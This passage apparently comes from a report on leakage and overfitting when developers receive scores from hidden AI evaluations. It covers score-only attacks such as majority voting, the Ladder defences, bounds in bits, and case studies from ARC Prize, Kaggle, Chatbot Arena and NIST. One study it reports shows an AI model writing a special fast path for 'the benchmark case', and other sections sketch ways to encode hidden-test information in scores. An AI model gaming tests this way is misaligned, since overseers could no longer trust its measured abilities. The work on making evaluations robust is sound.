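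Even so, a rival who knows a few scores may learn little from the next one, depending on how detailed it is. Suppose that prediction errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 4.6 points, and the predicted score lies in the middle of a 20-point band. The rival then has an 86% chance of naming the right band before it is released, so the release leaks only 0.22 bits about the band. If the prediction lies on the boundary between two bands, the release leaks about one bit. Releasing an exact whole-number score would leak about 4.1 bits about that score, because the rival had only a 6% chance of guessing it. These figures are rough because the real errors include more large misses than a bell curve does.

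Overlap also works against the developer, because a score on one test reveals something about skills that nobody has tested. A developer might agree to a mathematics test because its model's mathematical ability is already known, and the score could still give a rival a good idea of how well the model codes. BenchPress's predictions put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points.

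A rival may also know things about a model besides its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points with the model and benchmark names removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and fell to 3.50 when the names were included. In a confidential evaluation, the tester would normally know who made the model, so the tester could use similar background knowledge.

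### Models with unusual profiles

However, BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any earlier model. Its typical error varies about 40-fold from one model to another. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed a model's closest matches from the table, the errors rose. Predictions for new models also got worse when BenchPress had data only from older ones.

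This is a problem for developers because a company that discovers a new training method may well produce a model with an unusual profile. Each extra score would then surprise its rivals and show them where the new method helps. Later scores are therefore likely to reveal most when the developer has something new to hide, so the parties could not safely count them for less in a disclosure budget just because earlier models were predictable.

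The developer can check in advance which scores would surprise an outsider by running the public benchmarks privately and comparing its results with BenchPress's predictions. The tester cannot make the same check without seeing the scores that the developer wants to protect.

### Applying these results to confidential tests

None of these experiments used coarse grades from a confidential test. Li and Nikolić could ask as many questions as they liked and see the answers, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos used public scores, about four-fifths of which came from the developers. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and differences in how they run them can alone change a score by more than five points. Private tests of dangerous skills might overlap with each other either more or less than popular benchmarks do.

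Coarse grades would make a model's size harder to estimate, but less than one might expect. On Li's line, sizes from 1 billion to 10 trillion parameters correspond to scores from about 24% to 88%, which fall into four of the five 20-point bands. If scores followed the line exactly, a rival who saw only the band could guess the size within a factor of two 57% of the time, a leakage of 1.9 bits. Real scores scatter around the line, so the true leakage would be lower.

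Li found that 200 questions, mostly from his third tier, recover most of the information in the full set. A dishonest tester could hide 200 such questions in a much larger test and write code that grades only those. Questions about obscure museums would not normally appear in a test of hacking skill, but the developer cannot spot them if the test is confidential. The hidden questions would affect the result much less if the code had to weight every question equally. The developer therefore has good reason to inspect the scoring code even when it cannot inspect the test.

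The developer can also make a model look smaller or larger than it is. Nikolić assumes that developers are not trying to hide their models' sizes, and notes that a model trained to forget famous books would look smaller. Training a model to refuse obscure questions would have the same effect on Li's test. A small model with access to a database of facts could look large.

Testers can try to correct for refusals. When Li deducted two points for each wrong answer and none for each refusal, his estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while his estimate for GPT-4.1, which guesses more readily, fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. A tester choosing between these estimates would want to know how often the model refuses, but releasing that number would reveal more about the model.

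## Experiments that exploit a hidden test through its scores

Scores can also reveal information about a hidden test. A developer who tests successive models on the same hidden questions can keep every change that raises the score, including changes that help only on those questions. The measured score then rises above the *true score*, the average the model would get across all the questions the tester might have drawn. Statisticians call this overfitting. It means the tester can no longer trust the score, even if the developer never learns any of the questions.

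### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that uses nothing but scores. They were studying competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly submit answers to a set of questions and a public leaderboard shows how well they did. The correct answers stay hidden. For a yes-or-no test, the attack has four steps:

1. Fill in many answer sheets at random.
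2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Discard every sheet that scored below half.
4. Answer each question with the majority vote of the remaining sheets.

Here is an invented example with five questions and four random sheets:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (hidden) | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Sheet A | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 60% |
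| Sheet B (discarded) | no | yes | no | yes | no | 40% |
| Sheet C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |
| Sheet D | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| Majority of A, C and D | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 80% |

The three remaining sheets are random guesses that happened to score well on these questions. Their majority vote benefits from that luck, but the same method would get 50% on new questions.

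The attack also works on large tests. With 4,000 questions, the random sheets that beat 50% do so by only about 0.6 points on average, but the majority vote after 500 submissions would score about 58%. Blum and Hardt showed that the advantage grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to questions. They also simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 questions and another 8,000 in reserve. The final sheet's leaderboard score was much higher than its score on the reserve questions, which stayed close to 50%.

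Rounding scores is a poor defence because the attack still works when they are accurate only to within one divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a 1,000-question test, that is 3.2 percentage points, so rounding to whole-number percentages would not stop it.

In a confidential evaluation, the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot submit a list of answers. But it can submit a series of models, each of which answers yes or no by applying a different arbitrary formula to the text of the question. Each formula amounts to random guessing, but some will score above chance. The final model gives the majority answer of those formulas, which raises its score even though the developer still doesn't know what the questions were.

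### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder rule to prevent this. The leaderboard compares each new score with the best one reported so far. If the new score is better by more than a chosen step, the leaderboard reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best. With a two-point step, the leaderboard would report successive scores of 60.4%, 61.1%, 63.5%, 62.0% and 66.2% as 60%, 60%, 64%, 64% and 66%.

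Most random answer sheets set no record, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Each record makes the next one less likely, and the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to keep only the record-setting sheets and ran it against a version of the Ladder whose step is set by the statistical error in each comparison. The final score was too high by no more than the luckiest random sheet's score would have been.

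They also proved a limit by counting possible histories, much like the count for twelve model versions whose results never fall. With a five-point step, the reported score can rise only about 20 times. Someone could describe the whole history by listing when each rise happened and what the new score was. For a step of size *s* and *t* submissions, this takes at most

(1/*s* + 2) × log₂(4*t*/*s*) bits

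With a five-point step, the limit is 358 bits for 1,000 submissions and 578 bits for a million. If the leaderboard instead reported every score to the nearest five points, the limits would be about 4,390 bits and 4.39 million bits.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the Ladder's error guarantee by adding randomness. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error bound takes eight times as many questions under the original Ladder and about 5.7 times as many under the randomised version.

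A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder, because each account has its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but it requires the number of questions to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer could do the same by submitting models through subsidiaries or business partners, so the tester would need to count all of these tests together.

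### From released bits to a guarantee

The number of bits a developer has seen limits how far it can have overfitted the test, whatever strategy it used. Suppose the tester draws *N* questions at random from a large pool and scores each answer between 0 and 1. For one model chosen before the draw, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score differs from the true score by more than ε:

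P(gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²*N*)

A developer who has seen earlier scores chooses its model after the tester has drawn the questions. But if the feedback totals *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* possible transcripts, or complete records of the feedback. Each transcript leads the developer to one final model, if we treat any random choices in its strategy as made in advance. Someone who knew the strategy could therefore list all the possible final models, at most 2^*k* of them, before the tester drew any questions.

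The chance that at least one model on the list has a gap larger than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances. This step is called a union bound:

P(any gap > ε) ≤ 2^*k* × 2e^(−2ε²*N*)

Now set the right-hand side equal to β, the chance of failure the tester will accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − β, the gap between the measured and true scores is at most

√((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / 2*N*)

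Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a general form of this result. With β = 0.05, it gives:

| Bits of feedback | Largest gap with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a gap of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points | 740 |
| 1 | 4.7 points | 880 |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 2,100 |
| 100 | 19.1 points | 14,600 |
| 1,000 | 59.0 points | 139,000 |

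With 1,000 questions, releasing 100 bits widens the guaranteed margin of error from about 0.04 to 0.19, so a measured score of 70% could mean a true score as low as 51%. Restoring the original margin would take nearly 20,000 questions.

The formula also holds if *k* is the total maximal leakage about the test, which can be lower than the number of possible transcripts implies when the enclave adds noise. The feedback then raises the chance of a large gap by a factor of at most 2^*k*, by the column-maximum argument. For example, if the enclave flips one verdict in four, 100 verdicts leak at most 58 bits, and the guarantee is 0.15 instead of 0.19.

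A simple attack gets about halfway to this limit. Suppose a developer submits 100 random answer sheets to a 1,000-question test and learns only whether each one beat 50%. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that didn't, then combines all 100 by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet would score about 60% on the test, ten points above its true score.

The guarantee depends on the questions being a random sample from the pool and on the developer having no other information about them. A tester would have to check both assumptions. The first may be false for a small test that experts wrote by hand. The second is false if some questions have leaked into the model's training data, and the gap can then be much larger than the formula allows.

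### Overfitting is different from recovering the questions

The formula limits how misleading a score can be, but it does not measure how much of the test the developer has recovered. Suppose the developer instead uses its 100 bits to change one answer at a time and ask whether the score went up. This reveals 100 correct answers for certain, and guessing the other 900 gives a score of about 55%. The majority vote scores higher, at 60%, but does not establish any single answer for certain.

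A small leak can also matter a lot to the tester but barely affect the guarantee. For example, one bit might reveal whether the test covers chemistry, but it widens the guarantee only from 4.3 points to 4.7.

Under some scoring rules, a single score can reveal every answer. *Log-loss* penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. A developer can choose the model's probabilities so that, after subtracting a known constant, a correct answer of "yes" adds one unit to the total on the first question, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. A total of five units then means that the correct answers to the first and third questions are "yes" and the rest are "no". *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that one score is enough for any number of questions if it has enough digits. It also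 presents attacks that work with limited precision and added noise. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) reports that, in experiments with noisy scores, each attack took at most about 10 seconds to compute.

A whole-number percentage has far too few possible values to reveal 1,000 answers at once, so the parties should fix the number of digits in advance, especially for log-loss. These attacks recover only the answers to questions that Kaggle's participants can already read. In a confidential evaluation, the developer would need many more bits to reconstruct the text of the questions.

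Another precaution, recommended in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), is to judge contestants only on examples the system has never reported a score for. A tester could do this by using one set of questions during development and a separate set for the final decision.

### What one-bit feedback costs an honest developer

A tester that reports only whether each new model beat the developer's previous best releases at most one bit per submission. Bertran and colleagues found that this did not make the test much less useful to an honest developer. They had AI agents based on Claude, Anthropic's model, write and revise code to train other models. The eight tasks ranged from predicting income with census data to recognising images and modelling language. After each attempt, the agent received either a full numerical score or a single bit.

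On fresh data, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with full scores on all eight tasks. The agents often chose between quite different strategies, so knowing which was better may have been enough. On the five classification tasks, scores with one-bit feedback differed by at most 1.9 points between the reused data and fresh data.

Bertran and colleagues also got a better guarantee by limiting the number of improvements. They allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so a transcript that ends with the seventh depends only on which six of the other 49 attempts were improvements. There are about 14 million possibilities, or 23.7 bits instead of 50. With 5,000 questions, the guarantee widens only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

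The agents did not noticeably overfit with full scores either, so the main advantage of one-bit feedback here was the guarantee. They did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they scored more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, argues that reusing validation data inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It cites experiments in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of competition medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Errors in the agents' own reported scores caused part of that difference.

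Automated development often uses far more than one bit of feedback. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent improves the instructions and tools of another. After each round, the first agent sees the overall score on 50 validation tasks and a list of the tasks that its latest change fixed or broke. The score can reveal up to 5.7 bits, and the list can reveal up to 79 bits because each task may be fixed, broken or unchanged.

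### Tests with several scores

The Ladder works because a test with a single score has only one record to beat. But many AI tests report separate scores for skills such as coding and mathematics, and users weigh those skills differently. A model can therefore be the best for one user but not for another, so many more submissions count as improvements.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculated how many questions a test needs for its leaderboard to report the best score so far accurately under any weighting of the test's criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of that logarithm, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to a million triples the logarithm but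 multiplies the square root by 100.

Allouah and Duchi explain this with *frontier capacity*, the length of the longest possible series of models in which each new model beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. With a five-point margin, the series can contain at most 21 models if there is only one score, and at most 201 if there are ten criteria and users look at only one at a time. If users can mix the criteria in any proportion, the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Each model in the series gives the leaderboard's operators a reason to release another number based on the hidden questions.

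A leaderboard that names the best model without giving its score can still reveal that score. An attacker can submit a model with an unknown score alongside one with a known score and see which the leaderboard names. Repeating this with different known scores narrows down the unknown one, as in the threshold search. Allouah and Duchi proved that the required test size still grows with the square root of the number of submissions when there are many criteria.

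They also designed the *Frontier Ladder*, which extends Blum and Hardt's rule to several criteria. It records a new model's scores only if the model clearly improves on earlier models under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria. It adds noise to the comparisons and the released scores, using techniques from differential privacy. The Frontier Ladder achieves logarithmic growth for a fixed number of criteria, but no method can avoid square-root growth when there are many.

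To see whether real tests are vulnerable, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They began with two existing models that had different strengths. Each submission was a *router*, a random rule that sent each question to one of the two models. After seeing the feedback, they combined the successful routers by majority vote into a final router.

They compared two kinds of feedback. *Scalar feedback* released an overall score, and only when a router set a new record. *Pareto feedback* released a router's scores on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi called the final router a false winner if it ranked first against the original models on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. Over 250 trials per benchmark, the results were:

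| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the fresh questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the fresh ones.

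Scalar feedback produced many false winners on HELM Capabilities, even though only about two random routers per trial set a record. This was possible because the attacker also learns which routers set the records, and identifying one of 32,768 submissions can take 15 bits. In the same experiment, Pareto feedback released the task scores of about 1,018 random routers.

Requiring a larger improvement before releasing anything made the attack less effective. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Much larger margins also withheld real improvements, which made the published scores less accurate.

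Few confidential evaluations would allow this many submissions. The 2024 enclave pilot took 28 minutes. At that rate, 32,768 tests would take about 21 months, and the 2,048 used on LiveBench would take 40 days. A tester could rule out these attacks by limiting the number of rounds, though automated approval could make many rounds more practical. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development encounters this problem.

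### When nobody tries to game the test

Developers can exploit a test without meaning to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three leading models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to speed up programs for Apple's graphics processors. The 22 tasks covered scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new version of the program and received measurements of its speed and correctness. The system kept a new version only if its score beat the previous best. After the last round, Gallego tested the best version once on a setting that the search had not used, such as a different problem size.

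No prompt told the models to game the test. Still, of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the original program on the measured settings, 16 (30%) failed to carry their gains over to the new one. Gallego attributes the failures to four causes:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Speed-up on measured settings | Speed-up on new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the measured settings | 9 | Opus 4.7 on a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
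| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a cryptographic proof | 36.5× | Wrong answer |
| A strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on sorting values into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for a speed-up on the new setting | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a number transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the first example, every measured setting used the same value for one parameter. Opus added a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and left other values to slower code. It had not been instructed to cheat. In another example, Opus rewrote a shared routine, which made the program 2.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but only about a third as fast on the new setting. The code had no special branch for the measured settings, so searching for one would not have revealed the problem.

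The 30% figure excludes four winners that passed because their task descriptions disclosed the new setting and the models wrote code specifically for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the models no longer wrote code for those settings. In one case, GPT-5.5's speed-up on the new setting fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Testers therefore need to check their documentation, as well as their scores, for information that reveals the hidden test.

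Gallego's study was limited to one type of chip and one run per model on each task. An AI model classified the failures, and a second AI grader agreed on 15 of the 21 cases that both examined. Excluding the two benign cases puts the rate of real overfitting slightly below 30%, before counting the four that passed.

The models also received far more than one bit per round, because each round returned three speeds and three verdicts on correctness. Gallego counts 64 bits for each speed, which comes to about 1,920 bits over ten rounds. Telling the models only whether each version was an improvement would have released 10 bits. Much of the 1,920 is probably timing noise, but the models could still see which settings had improved. They also knew much more about the test than a developer in a confidential evaluation would, because the programs could read the settings as they ran.

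Gallego's upper limit on overfitting is the union bound multiplied by the range of possible scores. It covers every version tried along the way, but only the risk that a score is too high. With three measured settings and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is 1.33 times the full range for 10 bits of feedback and 14.9 times for 1,920 bits, so it is useless in both cases. Limiting overfitting to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings with 10 bits and 67,000 with 1,920.

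A matching lower limit shows that no proof could improve the formula by more than a constant factor. Suppose a model can sort questions, perhaps by some feature of their wording, into groups that are equally common in the pool. The developer pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a model that does well on the first group and badly on the second, and asks whether this model beats a neutral one. The answer shows which group has more questions in this test. The final model does well on the larger group in each pair and badly on the smaller one.

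Its true score is no higher than the neutral model's, because the groups are equally common in the pool. But after *k* comparisons, its measured score is too high by an average of at least

(σ/8) × √(2*k*/*N*)

where σ is how far the model can raise or lower its score on any one group. The proof requires at least eight questions per comparison. Like the upper limit, this grows with √(*k*/*N*).

For 1,000 questions and 100 bits, with σ at its maximum of 0.5, the formula guarantees an average overstatement of at least 2.8 points. Gallego's simulations suggest that the attack does much better than this, which would put the real figure at about 12.5 points. The upper limit is 19.1 points.

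Gallego also proved that the attack mostly fails if the model has to recognise individual settings and there are too many to list. A cryptographic program may have only a few standard values for one parameter, and a model can write special code for each. If the tester instead draws a problem size from 100,000 possibilities, special code for a few dozen sizes will rarely help. But a large range of settings protects only against programs that look for particular values. In the bucket-sorting example, Gemini's program had not tried to identify the setting, yet its speed-up disappeared when the new setting changed how the data were distributed.

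## What long-running leaderboards show about repeated scoring

Thousands of people have spent years submitting to the same hidden tests on leaderboards. This record shows what ordinary developers have done with repeated scores, while deliberate attacks show what a determined developer could do.

### 10,000 scores from 100 puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, runs contests based on these puzzles on Kaggle. Contestants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on hidden puzzles with no internet connection and returns a score. As in an enclave, the program can read the puzzles, but only the score is meant to come out.

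Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that contestants received about 10,000 scores over that time. They warn that each score is "a potential channel for information leakage, however small".

A score reported as a whole-number percentage can leak up to 6.66 bits, so 10,000 scores could leak at most about 66,600 bits. A 10-by-10 answer grid with ten possible colours per cell holds 332 bits, and 100 such grids hold 33,200. By this crude count, the scores could have revealed every answer, since the limit is about twice the information in the grids.

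No team learned nearly that much. The 2020 and 2024 contests alone drew 913 and 1,430 teams, so the average team saw about four scores, which could leak 28 bits. Even a team that submitted 200 times could have learned at most about 1,330 bits. Most scores also fell in a narrow range, since the best result was 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024. And a team that changes one part of its program will usually solve nearly the same puzzles, so its new score will be close to the old one.

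The majority-vote attack wouldn't work here either, because a random 10-by-10 grid would be right only about once in 10^100 tries. Nearly every random submission would score zero and reveal nothing.

A dishonest team could have learned much more from its scores than an honest one, though. Suppose its program can solve 34 of the puzzles and can identify them by checking each rule against the examples. The program could read the hidden puzzles and deliberately leave some blank so that the score encodes information about them. With 35 possible scores, each submission could carry 5.1 bits, and 200 submissions could carry about 1,026. That is only enough to copy three 10-by-10 answers, but it could reveal a lot about which kinds of rules the test uses.

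Teams can also use what other teams have learned from repeated scoring. ARC Prize requires contestants to publish their code before they receive an official private score, and the 2025 winners built on a 2024 entry. If that entry had been tuned to the private puzzles, later teams would have benefited from that tuning without using any submissions of their own.

### Did the scores become misleading?

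The organisers concluded that overfitting was a risk, but they did not measure any. Chollet and colleagues call the risk "substantial", while an ARC Prize blog post mentions only "some risk". *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) goes further and reports that ARC's own authors say it is overfit.

The organisers' figures allow a rough check. In mid-2024 they introduced another 100 hidden puzzles, which they call semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers. Two winning programs have scores on both sets:

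| Program | Reused private set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, 2020 winner | 20% | 17% |
| The ARChitects, 2024 winner | 53.5% | 56% |

The 2024 winner, which came after years of feedback, did slightly better on the newer puzzles. With only 100 puzzles in each set, luck alone would often produce differences of five to seven points. These results make very large overfitting unlikely, but a few points of it could easily go undetected.

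Theory is even less useful for a test this small. Once a developer has seen 43 scores given as whole-number percentages, the guarantee based on bits of feedback allows the measured score to be wrong by the full 100 points.

A gap between public and private puzzles is harder to interpret. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these puzzles, found that scores fell by 10–20% from the public set to the private one, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both. Developers can study the public puzzles directly, so a drop may have nothing to do with leakage through scores. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* suggests four possible causes: small samples, contamination, overfitting to the public examples, and a public set that was easier from the start.

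### How ARC Prize changed its tests

The organisers replaced the puzzles in 2025 and stopped using the same set for both the scores shown during the contest and the final ranking. In ARC-AGI-2, contestants see their scores on 120 semi-private puzzles during the contest, and a separate 120 private puzzles determine the final ranking. People found the two sets almost equally hard, with average accuracy differing by at most one percentage point.

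This mattered because the number of submissions kept growing. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest, which is more than the estimated number of scores from the previous four contests combined. By the same crude count, at up to 6.92 bits each, the running scores for those entries could have leaked about 105,000 bits about the running set. They could not leak anything about the final set, because they did not depend on it.

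ARC Prize also lists high scores for 2025 that appear to come from the running leaderboard. Three teams are on both that list and the list of final winners:

| Team | Running score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% |

All three scores fell. Overfitting could explain the drop, but so could luck, because a team's best running score tends to be a lucky one, and chance in the choice of puzzles could change these scores by four or five points. A separate final set corrects the ranking whichever explanation is right.

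It does not stop developers from training on puzzles that resemble the hidden ones. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the organisers noticed that its reasoning used ARC's numbering of colours, which their prompt had not mentioned. They took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on them, without any information from private scores. The organisers believe this has helped models, though they could not work out by how much.

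They therefore deliberately made the next version's private set different from its public one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on a test made of small video games with no instructions, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. The official leaderboard ignores scores on the public games. It also excluded harnesses, the software people wrap around a model to help it with a task, after early trials showed that their benefits could be narrow. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game and left it at zero on another.

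ARC Prize has since published a testing policy in which it tells AI companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool. It runs each configuration once, asks the companies not to retain the puzzles, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. But it sets no numerical limit on how many scores a company may receive, so it relies mainly on replacing the benchmark for protection.

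The organisers also watch the gap between public and semi-private scores because they think a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private set has leaked. This requires knowing how large the gap should be. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, whereas the later policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. For outside submissions, the policy accepts a difference of up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 3 on ARC-AGI-2. Modest overfitting could go unnoticed within the wider range.

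By late 2026, models were scoring close to the maximum on all three versions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score in March had been 0.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-3 result depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra solved everything with software that lets the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but scored 70.3% under the standard setup.

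The 2026 contests drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams. The best final score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Contestants had almost no feedback from those puzzles, so score leakage cannot explain much of the improvement. The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, mainly because models have become too good at the existing tests.

### Reassuring results from 2019

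Two studies from 2019 found that heavy reuse of a hidden test had caused surprisingly little overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. Kaggle normally splits its hidden test in two, using one part for the public leaderboard during the contest and the other for the final ranking. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their scores should have dropped on the other, especially near the top of the leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most of the exceptions were competitions with small public test sets or with two parts that were not random samples from the same data.

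The other study looked at image recognition, where researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two popular benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

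The pattern across models suggests that overfitting didn't cause those drops. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models with better scores really were better.

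Results for language models are more mixed. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse, while the leading models showed little sign of overfitting. However, anyone can read GSM8K's questions, so the results are better evidence about contamination than about leakage through scores.

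*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why so much reuse did so little harm. Models submitted to ImageNet tended to get the same images right and wrong far more often than their accuracy alone would imply. Testing many similar models gives fewer chances for one to do well by luck than testing the same number of dissimilar models.

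### Twenty-seven variants and one published score

The Kaggle study could compare every submission's two scores. On other leaderboards, outsiders see only the results that a developer chooses to publish.

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. Its operators let some developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

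Choosing the best of many results inflates the published score even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and chance in the votes typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Leaderboard visitors cannot correct for this unless they know how many variants the developer tried.

The developer also learns which changes people liked. If a rating has 1,000 plausible values, it can reveal about 10 bits of information. Outsiders would then get at most 10 bits from the one published rating, while the developer would get up to 270 bits from all 27 ratings. Counting only published scores could therefore understate the feedback to the developer by a factor of 27.

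Besides ratings, developers could collect the questions that visitors asked their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, training on arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar questions.

LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that it invited every developer to submit more models, and that a developer who chose to submit fewer was not being treated unfairly. It pointed out that it had described its policy on pre-release testing in March 2024, and argued that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about fairness, but they do not change how much a developer learns from its private tests, and that information would have to be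 counted in any disclosure budget.

ARC Prize requires contestants to publish their code before they learn their final scores, which works against this kind of selection. Singh and colleagues proposed similar restrictions for Chatbot Arena, including a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

### NIST's secret photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has tested face-recognition software for decades without giving vendors the test images. As Truong, Wang and colleagues describe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, NIST runs every vendor's software on the same *sequestered* images, meaning that it keeps them secret during the test and often afterward. It then publishes detailed reports on how each product performed.

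NIST also limits how often developers can submit. In the continuing version of its test, it has generally allowed each developer one new submission every four months. At that rate, a developer would need about 11,000 years to make the roughly 32,000 submissions used in the largest attacks on language-model benchmarks.

Limiting submissions does little to limit the detail in each report. A report with ten three-digit error rates could leak almost 100 bits, so three such reports a year could leak nearly 300. If the same three tests reported only pass or fail, they would leak at most three bits.

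NIST can enforce all this because vendors trust it with their software and it does not sell a competing product. Two rival companies or governments might not agree on any such evaluator.

### Why past reassurance is a weak guide for rivals

Kaggle and ImageNet provide strong evidence that many developers, with the tools and incentives of the time, could reuse a large test without making its scores useless. A controlled attack shows how badly a test can fail when someone sets out to exploit it. We can't infer the most a rival could do from the finding that few people exploited these tests in the past.

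Kaggle's contestants had good reason not to exploit the public scores. Their prizes depended on data that those scores did not cover, so tuning a model to the public leaderboard could cost them money. But in a confidential test between rivals, the released score might itself decide whether a model gets approved, so a developer could benefit from raising it by any means.

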